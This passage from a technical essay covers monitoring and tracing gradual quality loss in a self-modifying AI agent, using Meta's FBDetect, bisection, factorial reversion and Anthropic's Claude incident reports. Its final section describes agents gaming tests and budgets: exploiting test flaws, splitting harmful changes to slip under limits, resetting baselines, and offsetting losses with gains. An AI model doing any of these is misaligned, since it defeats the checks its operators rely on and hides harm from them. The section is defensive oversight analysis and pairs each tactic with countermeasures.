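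FBDetect measures subroutines with little overhead by recording at regular intervals which ones each server is running. A subroutine that appears in 8 of 100 samples accounts for about 8% of CPU use. If a subroutine normally uses 0.1% of CPU, a rise of 0.005 percentage points is a 5% increase.

#### Sudden and gradual regressions

FBDetect has separate detectors for sudden and gradual regressions. The one for sudden regressions, called the short-term detector, uses CUSUM and a second algorithm to find the most likely moment of change, then keeps the result if a significance test rejects "no change" at the 1% level. On FrontFaaS it runs with two settings at once. One checks every 30 minutes for regressions of at least 3%, while the other looks for regressions as small as 0.005% and needs several more hours of data.

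The long-term detector first removes regular daily or weekly patterns. It then compares the level at the end of the recent data with an earlier level and reports a regression if the difference exceeds a threshold. If a straight line fits the rise well, the detector dates the regression to the start of the trend.

Like any rolling baseline, this comparison can miss a steady rise because it measures only the increase within the latest window. That window is nine days in the long-term setting for Meta's advertising services, so a subroutine whose CPU use grew by 0.01 points a day would gain at most 0.09 points, just below the 0.1-point threshold. The detector would never report it, although the increase would exceed 3.6 points in a year.

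#### From 3.96 million candidates to 210

In one month, the short-term detector found 3.96 million possible changes on FrontFaaS, nearly all of them brief disturbances such as server failures, maintenance or bursts of traffic. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, the later journal version, give the number left after each filter:

| Filter | What it removes | Candidates left |
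|---|---|---|
| (before filtering) | | 3,960,000 |
| Recovery | Changes that soon disappear | 10,850 |
| Regular patterns | Daily or weekly ups and downs | 8,460 |
| Size | Changes below the threshold | 5,150 |
| Overlapping windows | Repeat sightings of one change | 4,600 |
| Fast grouping | Similar changes with a likely common cause | 1,120 |
| Cost shifts | Work that moved between subroutines | 650 |
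| Slow grouping | The same problem in different metrics | 210 |

The long-term detector started with 1,090 candidates and ended with 12.

Meta's recovery filter, now in its third version, removes 99.7% of the candidates. The first version looked for a later change in the opposite direction, but a brief dip after a real regression could make it discard the regression. The second compared the latest values with an earlier period, and failed when that period contained a spike. The current version sorts values into 20 bands and checks whether the values after the change fall mostly in bands that were rare before. If they don't, it keeps the candidate only if the rise is large, lasting and still present at the end of the data.

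FBDetect's cost-shift filter addresses false alarms caused by measuring subroutines separately. If a developer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second appears to get worse although the program as a whole does not. The filter checks whether the total for a related group of subroutines has also risen. An agent's metrics can mislead in the same way, for example if the agent replaces one tool with another and the time spent on the new tool rises.

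#### How many reports were right

FBDetect sent FrontFaaS developers 217 reports in a month. The developers classified 70 of them, 49 as true regressions and 21 as false alarms. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether the problem had been real, and took no action on the other 24. If the 70 are typical, 30% of all the reports were false alarms. But nobody knows whether they are typical, and depending on how many of the other 147 were real regressions, the share of false alarms could be anywhere from 10% to 77%.

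Fifteen of the 21 false alarms were cost shifts that the filter had missed. Confirmed regressions ranged from 0.005% to 3.9% of CPU use. Reports of small regressions were no more likely to be false than reports of large ones, and the largest, at 15%, was a false alarm.

Missed regressions are harder to count. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect had reported two of them, but developers didn't act in time. In the third, the developer had not sent the relevant metric to FBDetect, and the fourth was a capacity-planning problem. These incidents were all large enough for people to notice, so they don't show how many tiny regressions FBDetect missed.

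FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and in 71 of those the true cause was among its top three suggestions. Developers found the cause of only six more. In a separate sample of 61 true regressions whose cause had not been identified, 28 had no single clear cause, most often because a new feature had involved many changes.

Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, Yahoo's anomaly detection system, on about 35,000 time series, 76 of which had true regressions. A false positive rate of about 2% would produce more than 700 false alarms, so over 90% of investigations would be wasted. Only one of the three EGADS algorithms could stay below that rate, and it missed 84% of the true regressions. The comparison favours FBDetect, because all 76 true cases came from its own reports and the paper assumes it missed none. But it still shows how low the false positive rate has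 to be when true regressions are rare.

### Measuring the error rates of the monitor

The journal version also covers ServiceLab, which tests changes at Meta before release by running the old and new versions side by side. The regressions below 1% that it caught on the FrontFaaS platform would have totaled 545% of the platform's capacity over five years, or more than two million machines.

ServiceLab's engineers measure its false positive rate by regularly comparing two identical versions, so that any significant difference is a false positive. Over two months they did this for 6,783 metrics. The median metric had a false positive rate of 0.6%, but the worst tenth had rates of 40% or more. A test's theoretical error rate can therefore be badly wrong for some metrics, so operators who run the reference version against itself should check each metric separately.

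To measure missed detections, they add a known slowdown to one of the two identical versions, such as one useless instruction for every hundred. Operators of an agent could similarly change a random 1 in 160 of the current version's successes to failures, which lowers its success rate by half a percentage point. Repeating this on stored results would show how long the alarm actually takes to go off.

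False alarms also affect how people respond to real alarms. Wang and colleagues examined 486 code changes that both ServiceLab and FBDetect had flagged. In 482 cases, developers had released the change despite ServiceLab's warning. The warning was correct in 262 of these cases and false in the other 220. The sample leaves out warnings that developers heeded, so it doesn't show how often they ignore ServiceLab. But nearly half of these ignored warnings were false, which helps explain why developers might not trust the rest. An estimate of the harm from false alarms should therefore include some of the real alarms that people later ignore.

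Developers often close a report without saying whether it was correct, which makes the false alarm rate hard to track. Meta now uses a small language model to classify reports based on the developers' comments. Together with a few fixed rules, this reduced a backlog of 1,278 unclassified reports to 379. When the system labelled a report a cost shift, it was right 97% of the time, but it found only 63% of the cost shifts.

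### What carries over to an agent with few evaluations

Meta has far more data than the operators in the running example. Half a million servers, each sampled once a minute, produce 120 million samples in four hours. Each nightly test produces 1,600 paired results, so collecting as many would take about 200 years.

Dividing the measurement into parts also helps less with task success than with CPU use, because CPU use is a sum over thousands of subroutines, while a task either succeeds or fails. Separating the results into ten types of task, as described earlier, improves sensitivity by a factor of about 3 at best, rather than 110. With 12,000 types, most would have no tasks on a given night. The method suits an agent's costs and running times better, because these are sums over individual steps and tool calls.

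FBDetect can wait a few hours to see whether a problem disappears, but a nightly monitor needs several more nights, and the agent makes ten more changes each night. However, the paired comparison already cancels many of the temporary disturbances that FBDetect has to filter out.

The tolerable share of false alarms also depends on how many people handle the reports. With tens of thousands of developers, 217 reports a month is about one per developer every four years. On a team of five, each developer would have to handle about 43 a month, and a 30% share of false alarms would be much harder to tolerate.

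Meta's method for testing the training of machine-learning models is a closer match, because GPU time is too expensive to repeat every test. ServiceLab runs benchmarks continuously as the software changes, usually without repeating them for each version. Most changes do no harm, so results from successive versions serve as repeated measurements of nearly the same system. FBDetect checks the series for a decline, and ServiceLab runs repeated trials on selected versions to find the cause only after a decline is detected. In one case, ServiceLab found the responsible change among 11,769 suspects with 25 tests in four and a half hours. This search works only when a single change causes a loss large enough for repeated trials to measure, and the losses in the running example are too small for that.

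## Finding which changes caused the loss

By the time a monitor detects the decline in the running example, about 47 nights have passed and the agent has merged about 470 changes. Together they have lowered the success rate by 0.94 points. To undo the harmful changes and keep the useful ones, the operators need to know when the loss began and which of the changes since then caused it.

### Estimating when the loss began

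A change merged before the loss began can't have caused it alone, so a reliable starting date leaves fewer changes to check. The last night on which the CUSUM total was zero roughly dates the start, but it can easily be wrong by weeks. After a sudden half-point drop, a starting date 20 nights too early typically fits the results only about 12 times worse than the true date, and the agent makes 200 changes in that time.

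The operators therefore need a range of dates, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is misleading after an alarm. It assumes that the amount of data was fixed in advance, but here the data end at the alarm, when the latest results were unusually bad. The alarm may also be false. Saha and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* that if a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, no range of dates ending at the alarm is guaranteed to contain the true date 95% of the time. Suppose the drop comes on night 3,000 and the false alarm interval is 1,000 nights. The first alarm then has about a 95% chance of coming before the drop, in which case every date up to the alarm is wrong.

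Saha and Ramdas aim for a guarantee that applies only to true alarms: if the loss had begun by the time of the alarm, the range of dates contains the true start date with the stated probability. Two older methods were designed to give the same guarantee, but they work only with CUSUM and require knowing the exact distribution of results before and after the change. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations, the ranges from these methods contained the true date too rarely.

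#### A method without assumptions about the distribution

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, remove the need to know either distribution. Their method considers each possible starting night t in turn:

1. Take the results from night t onwards and rank each new one among those since t. If t is the true starting night, every rank is equally likely.
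2. Bet against that, using the betting method behind e-processes. If t is too early, the stretch begins with healthy nights, the later results keep ranking low, and the stake grows.
3. Make the same kind of bet backwards from night t − 1, which catches dates that are too late.
4. Rule out night t if either stake ever exceeds 1/(αr), where r is the probability that a healthy system would have reached night t without a false alarm.

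If the alarm is true, the remaining nights include the true start with probability at least 1 − 2α. The factor r corrects for false alarms that could have ended the record earlier. With α at 5% and a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights, r is about 0.61 for night 500, so the stake has to exceed 33 instead of 20.

In one of their tests, a stream of handwritten digits changed from 80% threes to 80% sevens at item 400, and the 90% range for the change ran from item 396 to item 407. In another, red wine entered a stream of white wine at bottle 400, and the method established with 90% confidence that the first 386 bottles were white. The range would be much wider for a half-point drop in a noisy success rate, because that change is far smaller than either of these.

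The method also assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter within the healthy stretch or within the degraded one. A slide breaks the second assumption because each night tends to be slightly worse than the one before. The forward bet can then rule out the true start and leave only later dates, wrongly clearing some of the harmful changes. The backward bet relies only on the healthy nights, so it still gives a valid latest date for the start. Operators can therefore use this method to find a night by which a slide had begun, but not to rule out earlier changes.

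### Bisection

*Bisection* is the standard way to find a harmful change in an ordered list. The operators test the version halfway through the list. If that version already shows the loss, the harmful change is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. They then repeat the test on the half that contains the change. With 470 changes, this takes nine tests, provided that one change caused the whole loss and every test result is correct.

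With a noisy success rate, each test needs many tasks. Suppose a single change lowered the rate by 1 point and the operators use one nightly batch per step, meaning 1,600 tasks run on both the reference version and the version being tested. If they call any measured loss above half a point real, each step is right 69% of the time and all nine are right only 4% of the time. Limiting the error to 1% per step, for a 91% chance of finding the culprit, takes far more:

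| Loss caused by the culprit (points) | Nightly batches per step | Nightly batches for nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 22 |
| 1 | 22 | 195 |
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 19,500 |
| 0.002 | 5.4 million | 49 million |

At 50 cents a run, a batch costs $1,600, so finding a 1-point culprit this way costs about $312,000.

Ocariza, in *On the Effectiveness of Bisection in Performance Regression Localization*, calculates the chance that bisection identifies the right commit when the measurements vary. In one simulated case, the average rose from 8,627 to 8,743, only about an eighth of the original standard deviation. Even with the best threshold between good and bad measurements, bisection was right 2.3% of the time. The choice of threshold matters a great deal when the shift is large. In one such case, the chance of success ranged from 13.5% to 99.9%. Ocariza also read 310 reports of performance losses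 in 17 software projects and found that most did not contain enough information to choose the threshold well.

#### Searching with unreliable tests

Repeating every test until its result is almost certain wastes effort, because later results can correct an earlier mistake. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower limit on the number of noisy yes-or-no answers that any search needs. With 470 suspects and answers that are right 69% of the time, reaching the same 91% reliability takes at least about 90 answers, so a better search could save up to about half of the 195 batches.

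Google uses a search of this kind. It runs most tests only at selected versions of its code, so when a test fails, any change since the last pass could be responsible. The failure may also be a fluke, because many tests sometimes fail even when the code is fine. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that assigns a probability to each of these changes and to the possibility that none of them is responsible. Suppose a test fails by chance 20% of the time. If it fails at a given version, the method multiplies the probability of every later change, and of no change being responsible, by 0.2, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If it passes, the method rules out every change up to that version, because a truly broken test never passes. The method next runs the test at the first version where the cumulative probability reaches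 one half.

Henderson and colleagues compared their method with plain bisection on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which were flukes. When a change had really caused the failure, their method found it about 97.5% of the time and plain bisection about 96.1%. The difference was much larger for flukes, because plain bisection has no way to report that no change caused the failure. They checked the results by rerunning the tests on the suspected version and the one before it, at least eight times each. Operators of an agent need a similar check, such as removing the suspected change from the current version and measuring whether the loss disappears on fresh tasks.

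Google's search is efficient largely because a single pass rules out part of the list. A pass can't do this when a change only lowers the success rate, because some tasks still succeed after the change. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool that extends the approach to changes in a pass rate, such as a model evaluation that used to pass 95% of the time and now passes 75%. The tool doesn't need to know either rate in advance, and it tests the version whose result should reduce the uncertainty most. Each run still provides less evidence when the drop is smaller. If the success rate fell from 80% to 79%, a failed task raises the odds that the version has the lower rate by only 5%.

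### Using prior suspicion

Ordinary bisection treats every change as equally likely to have caused the loss, so it tests the version halfway through the changes. If some changes are more likely causes than others, the operators can instead test the version for which the cause is about equally likely to come before or after.

*FONTE* (An, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses the code that a failing test runs to score the commits that may have caused the failure. It discards commits that never touched that code, then those that changed only its style. It scores the rest by how suspicious their code looks, with a discount for older commits. In an earlier study of 703 bugs, the first filter alone cut the number of candidate commits to 12.4% of the original on average. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (An, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extended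 the evaluation to 206 bugs whose true source was known, and weighted bisection took fewer steps than ordinary bisection in 98% of cases. On SAP's HANA database, which has more than 10 million lines of code, the true source was among the five highest-ranked commits for 87% of the failures studied.

*BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) weights the search using only the positions of past culprits. In 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database, half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of commits. The weighting reduced the number of search steps by about 26% on average. It may help less in the running example, because 0.69% of GCC's history is about 1,500 commits, over three times as many as the list of suspects.

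For an agent, records of individual tasks are probably a better guide. If logs show which prompts, memory entries and tools each task used, operators can set aside changes to those that the failing tasks didn't use. Separating the results by type of task also makes each test cheaper. If one change caused the whole loss of 0.94 points and all of it falls on one of ten equally common types of task, bisection needs about 390 paired tasks of that type per step. The whole search would then cost roughly $3,500, compared with $350,000 using the overall success rate.

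### Where bisection breaks down

All these searches assume that a single change caused the loss. If the harm is spread evenly over the 470 changes, the halfway version has lost 0.47 points, so both halves contributed. The search still returns one change, because it discards half of the remaining list at each step. If a version is classed as bad once it has lost half a point, the search returns the 250th change, where the accumulated loss reaches that threshold, but undoing that change recovers only 0.002 points.

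*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives the example of finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population. The paper notes that tests become much less reliable near that dose, because slightly higher and lower doses have almost the same effect. Finding the crossing point in a gradual decline is similar. Neighbouring versions are just as hard to tell apart, so the search would use most of its test budget choosing between changes that did equal harm.

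If two changes are harmful only together, bisection identifies only the later one. *Delta debugging*, Zeller's search method, can find both. It splits the changes into halves and applies each half alone to the old version. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both pass, the failure must need changes from each half, so the method searches the first half with the whole second half applied, then the reverse. In Zeller's example, this finds the two responsible changes among eight in seven tests. It takes 14 tests when the failure requires all eight.

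Unlike bisection, delta debugging applies changes out of their original order, so some combinations won't run. For example, a change may edit a function that an earlier change added. Zeller treats such a result as neither a pass nor a failure, and tries again with smaller groups, which are closer to a version known to work. This can double the number of tests. Keeping related changes together, such as those to the same file or from the same day, avoids many of the combinations that won't run.

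Delta debugging works poorly when harm is spread evenly across many changes, because it is meant for failures caused by one particular set of changes. If a version counts as failing when it is more than half a point below the reference, any 251 of the 470 changes are enough to make it fail, so the set the method returns would depend on how it happened to split the list. Real losses are often like this to some degree. At Meta, nearly half of a sample of unexplained regressions had no single clear cause.

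### Reverting random halves

Operators can instead estimate the effects of all the changes at once. For each batch, they build a version of the agent, keeping or reverting each change at random with equal probability, and measure its success rate. Statisticians call this a *factorial experiment*. After many batches, each change has been present in about half of them, and its estimated effect is the average success rate with the change minus the average without it.

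Suppose there are 64 changes, each of which costs 0.1 points, for a total loss of 6.4 points. With a standard error of 1 point per nightly batch and N batches, the standard error of each estimated effect is

√(1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2)) = 2/√N

Reducing this to 0.05 points, half the size of the effects, takes 1,600 batches. All 64 estimates come from the same batches, so adding more changes to the experiment barely increases the number of batches needed. The operators should estimate the effects together by regression, since simple averages also pick up noise from whichever of the other 63 changes happen to be present.

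Testing one change at a time means comparing the current version with 64 others, each with one change removed. If all 65 versions get the same number of batches, each needs 800 to match the factorial design's precision, or 52,000 in total. Every comparison uses the current version, so giving it eight times as many batches as each of the others reduces the total to about 32,000, which is still 20 times as many as the factorial design needs.

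The operators can do better still by replacing the reference version with a mirror image of each random version, which keeps exactly the changes that the random version reverts, and running both on the same tasks. Every batch then compares two informative versions. If their results have the usual correlation of 0.5, 400 batches are enough, at a cost of $640,000.

They can also accept less certainty about individual changes. Suppose 48 of the 64 changes each lower the score by 0.1 points and the other 16 each raise it by 0.1 points, for a net loss of 3.2 points. After 100 mirrored batches, the estimated effect has the right sign for 84% of the changes. Reverting every change that looks harmful recovers about 3.8 points on average, whereas reverting all 64 recovers 3.2. The operators should then measure the improvement again on new tasks.

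None of these methods is practical for the original running example, where measuring 470 effects of 0.002 points each with a standard error of 0.001 would take a million mirrored batches. The operators could instead combine the changes into eight blocks of about 59. Each block would account for a loss of 0.12 points, and 400 batches would show whether one was much worse than the rest. It makes sense to group the changes by type, with prompt edits in one block and new memory entries in another. If the agent writes harmful memory entries but good code, this grouping will reveal the difference, which random grouping would hide by making all the blocks look alike.

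#### Changes that depend on each other

Like delta debugging, random reversion has difficulty with changes that only work together. When one change requires another, a random version has a one-in-four chance of keeping the first and reverting the second, and so failing to run. With ten such pairs, only about 6% of random versions would run. The simplest solution is to treat dependent changes as one block and estimate their joint effect.

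Some dependencies between changes don't cause an error when only one of the changes is reverted. If the agent wrote 30 memory entries while following a bad prompt, restoring the old prompt leaves those entries in place. The experiment would then underestimate the harm the prompt caused. If the logs record which version of the agent made each change, operators can revert the entries along with the prompt.

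#### Interactions and Shapley shares

When changes interact, the harm attributed to each one depends on the method. Suppose three changes lower the success rate by 2 points when all three are present and do nothing otherwise:

| Method | First change | Second change | Third change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure each change as it is merged | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove one at a time from the current version | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
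| Revert random halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

The random halves give 0.5 because the other two changes are both present only a quarter of the time. *Shapley shares*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, are based on every possible order of merging the changes. A change's share is the loss that appears when it is merged, averaged over those orders. The shares add up to the total loss, and changes that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.

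Calculating the Shapley shares exactly would require the success rate of every combination of changes, and 64 changes have about 18 billion billion combinations. The operators can instead estimate the shares by sampling random orders, or by repeating the random reversion with different proportions of the changes kept and averaging the results. A change's Shapley share equals its own effect if the changes don't interact, and equals the estimate from random halves if they interact only in pairs.

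Shapley shares are useful for accounting, such as working out what proportion of a year's losses came from memory edits, but they are a poor guide to what to revert. In the example, each change gets a third of the blame, but removing any one of them recovers the full 2 points. The second row of the table shows directly what to revert.

The factorial experiment can also estimate interactions between pairs of changes, but the standard error is twice that for a single change, so the same precision takes four times as many batches. The 64 changes form 2,016 pairs, and by chance alone about 46 of them would look harmful by more than two standard errors. It is more practical to test a few pairs that seem likely to interact based on the logs, such as two edits to the same prompt.

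### Two investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two accounts of tracing a vague decline in quality to its causes. Each decline had only three causes, all of them changes made by people, but both were difficult to investigate.

The first account, from September 2025, covers three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests when it began on August 5. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third, in a compiler, interfered with the choice of the next word. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other and did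 not point to any one cause.

The second account, from April 2026, concerns the coding tool Claude Code:

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Users of two models who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Users of three models |

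Anthropic reports that the changes together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline because each affected different traffic on a different schedule. The first two overlapped for almost two weeks, and the third arrived six days after Anthropic fixed the second, so a single trend line through this period would look like one long problem. The company began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

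The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it did so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code with access to the related repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, which suggests that having a newer model review suspect changes is a quick step to try before any statistical search.

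The third cause was a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. Anthropic's engineers found the problem by *ablation*, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. They used a broader set of evaluations than before, and on one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or the statistical uncertainty. A drop in one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in both models.

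This was the one-at-a-time method in the second row of the table above. It suited the problem because a system prompt has few lines, the effect was large, and the instruction did its harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing a line from the finished prompt reveals this kind of harm, which testing the line when it is added can miss if the other changes come later.

### What to arrange beforehand

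Most of these methods work only if the operators have prepared for them. Operators need to be able to switch off each change separately, so the agent should not combine a prompt edit, a new tool and a settings change in a single commit. Each memory entry should have its own identifier. Prompt lines are easy to remove individually, but code changes become harder to separate as later work builds on them. A scheduled job could try to revert a sample of recent changes and report any that can no longer be reverted cleanly.

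Staggering releases can also help identify which changes caused a loss. If the agent's prompt edits take effect one week and its memory edits the next, a drop in either week points to one type of change. If the decline is slow and nightly noise is 1 point, the releases would have to be months apart instead of a week. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might reduce the model's ability, which makes it easier to connect a loss to its cause.

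In a randomised release, each new change is active for a random half of users' tasks, independently of the other changes, so ordinary use becomes a factorial experiment with no extra runs. Estimating each change's effect with a standard error of 0.05 points takes about 2.6 million tasks. A service with a million tasks a day would reach that in under three days, but the running example, with 1,000 a day, would need seven years. The method requires a reliable way to tell whether real tasks succeeded, and each harmful change affects half of the tasks until the results are in. It is also much easier to apply to prompts and settings than to code.

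Operators need complete logs. For every change, they should record the time, the version it started from and the agent's reason for making it. For every task, they should record the result and the prompts, memory entries and tools the agent used. The logs must also cover things the agent did not change, such as the base model, the grader and any experiments running at the same time, since unrelated experiments hid the cause at Anthropic. Operators also need a way to rebuild and run old versions, because bisection and random reversion both require it.

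### When to stop looking and revert a block

Finding which changes caused a loss can easily cost more than the loss itself. With the costs assumed earlier, the 0.94-point loss costs $188 a day. Testing the halfway version accurately enough to distinguish a loss of 0.47 points from either zero or 0.94 takes about 72 batches, or $115,000. This one step of the search costs as much as about 20 months of the loss.

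The result of that step helps show whether another is worthwhile. If nearly all the loss lies on one side, a single change may be responsible, and each further step takes about the same amount of testing or less. If the loss divides evenly, the next step has to measure differences half as large, which takes four times as much testing. Two even splits in a row are a good reason to stop, because even a perfect search would probably end with a long list of changes that each did very little harm.

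The operators in the running example should therefore start with the quickest checks. They can look for a type of task that accounts for most of the loss, read the changes those tasks used, and ask a strong model to review them. If one change is clearly the likely cause, they can remove it and measure the effect. Otherwise, they should revert the whole block of changes to the latest version that plausibly predates the decline, even though this discards some useful work.

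After reverting, the operators can keep investigating a saved copy of the degraded version while users have the older one. They can also restore the reverted changes in groups, beginning with those that had a clear benefit, and test each group against the reference version before releasing it. If a group fails, the operators have fewer changes to examine, and users never receive that group.

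## How limits and budgets are gamed

After the operators revert a block of changes, the agent goes back to work under the same tests, budgets and alarms. It may then *game* them, which means satisfying a rule while defeating its purpose. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a process that keeps every change that passes the tests will gradually accumulate changes whose harm the tests don't detect.

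### Selection without intent

Suppose half of the agent's proposed changes raise the test score by 0.05 points and lower the success rate on some untested kind of task by 0.05 points, while the other half do the opposite. The proposals are then harmless on average. If the operators test each change on 1,600 tasks and keep it when the measured score goes up, they keep 52% of the changes that help the score and 48% of those that hurt it. The average accepted change then lowers the untested success rate by 0.002 points, or 7.3 points over 3,650 accepted changes. This ordinary approval rule can therefore produce the decline in the running example even when the agent is unbiased.

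*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real case in which an automated process revised a prompt and a language model graded the results. One revision raised the share of explanations that the grader accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the system did not become more precise at identifying defects.

Wahi also presents a small numerical model in which a scorer gives its highest mark to a poor answer that the system produces once in 200 attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true quality of a single attempt averages 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight attempts raises the average to 0.68, because the scorer is right about most answers. Choosing from 4,096 attempts lowers it to 0.10, because the poor answer almost always appears and gets the highest score. More searching eventually makes the result worse even though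 the system doesn't learn or plan.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general result about an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities. If the operators give a quality the weight w, the agent behaves as if the weight were

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures that quality

(1 − λ)w if it does not

where r is the quality's weight in the evaluation and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Unmeasured qualities lose the most weight relative to their true importance, so they get too little effort. For example, take two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation measures only one of them, with r equal to w and λ at one half, the agent spends 80% of its effort on that one. The measured quality ends up 26% higher than with an even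 split and the unmeasured one 37% lower, for an overall loss of 5%.

This argument adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. It proves that unmeasured qualities are neglected relative to the ideal balance, not that they decline in absolute terms. The neglect is milder when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the tools can interact. Going from 10 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical.

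Models can also game tests actively, by exploiting flaws in them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 did this 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey advises against counting such exploits and the neglect of unmeasured qualities in a single rate, because the two have different causes.

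### Splitting changes and resetting the baseline

An agent can easily satisfy a limit on individual changes by making smaller ones. A change that lowers the score by 3 points has a 16% chance of passing the 1,600-task test with a 2-point threshold. If the agent splits the same loss into ten steps of 0.3 points and the operators compare each step with the version before it, all ten pass 63% of the time. If they compare each step with the frozen reference version, all ten pass about once in 700 attempts. Banning splitting would be a mistake, because an agent may have good reasons for it, such as making changes easier to review. If operators measure the total loss, splitting doesn't help the agent get around the limit.

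Environmental regulators have long faced this problem. US states must review projects that would make clean water dirtier, but many exempt projects with trivial effects. In *Kentucky Waterways Alliance v. Johnson* (2008), the Sixth Circuit sent back the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of five such exemptions in Kentucky. The agency had judged each exemption separately, but the court ruled that the legal question was how much harm they allowed together.

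Draft guidance from EPA (2024) recommends a cumulative cap. A state measures the water quality at the start, records how much of the remaining margin each project uses, and requires a full review of every project once the total reaches the cap. Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental agency, treats an increase in pollution as trivial if it uses at most 2.5% of the margin. If it uses between 2.5% and 10%, officials must also assess the cumulative effect. The agency tracks every increase it allows.

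European law shows why a rule against splitting has to be explicit. EU law requires an environmental assessment for high-voltage power lines longer than 15 kilometres. In a judgment excerpted by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the EU's Court of Justice applied this requirement to a cross-border line with less than 15 kilometres in one of the countries, and held that a project cannot be split to avoid the law. But *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, by Stangl, explains that in 2022 the same court decided that dividing an oil and gas exploration project to fit national size limits did not in itself break a different directive.

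Resetting the baseline has the same effect as splitting, because it removes earlier losses from the comparison. It can happen by accident when a team replaces the reference version, rewrites the tests or switches to a new base model. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the FDA tells medical device manufacturers to compare every modified version with the version it last cleared, however many smaller changes came in between. The baseline moves only when the agency reviews and clears a new version, and the manufacturer must apply for that clearance if the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

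Small errors can also build up in a company's accounts. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. The "rollover" method counts only this year's $20, which may be too small to matter, while the "iron curtain" method counts the whole $100. Some companies using the rollover method had built up errors so large that correcting them would have distorted a year's results, and some of those companies concluded that the errors should stay in the accounts forever.

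The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. If the company corrects the whole $100 in one year, the final balance is right, but that year's results include $80 that belongs to earlier years. The SEC therefore requires companies to use both methods and correct the accounts if either one shows a material error. Operators of an agent can likewise limit both the total loss against the reference version and the loss since the last quarter. The second limit catches a recent decline that follows a large gain.

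### Credits, offsets and displaced harm

Some budgets refill, which lets earlier successes offset later harm. Approval rules based on alpha-investing restore part of the error budget after certain events, and a degradation budget can work the same way if gains count as credit. An agent that starts with many easy improvements could then lose several points without exceeding the limit. A budget that refills on a schedule has a similar flaw, since an allowance of 1 point a quarter permits a loss of 4 points a year. Treating a proven gain as the new standard, and never as credit, fixes both flaws.

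Gains in one area can also hide losses in another. If the nightly tasks fall into ten equal types, one type can drop by 9 points while the other nine rise by 1 point each, and the average stays the same. US air pollution rules let factories count reductions in emissions when calculating whether a modification needs a full permit. EPA (2024) proposed counting only reductions that regulators can enforce. For an agent, a gain should offset a loss only within the same type of task, and only if the operators protect the gain from then on. Otherwise the agent could later lose the gain while the harm remains.

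Harm can also move somewhere nobody is measuring. In its water guidance, EPA asks officials to consider what happens to pollutants that a company keeps out of a river, since burning them may pollute the air and spreading them on land may damage the soil. Similarly, an agent that has to finish more tasks within a time limit might write code that is harder to maintain. Wang and Huang suggest listing the qualities that matter, estimating how much each one counts in the evaluation, and adding tests for those that count too little.

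A few kinds of change should never count as too small to review. The EPA recommends against exempting trivial additions of chemicals that build up in living things, because even extremely small amounts can do significant harm. The equivalent for an agent might be changes to its permissions, its safeguards or the tests. Direct restrictions are often the simplest protection. For example, Wahi points out that an agent can't copy stored answers it can't see.

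### What any alarm lets through

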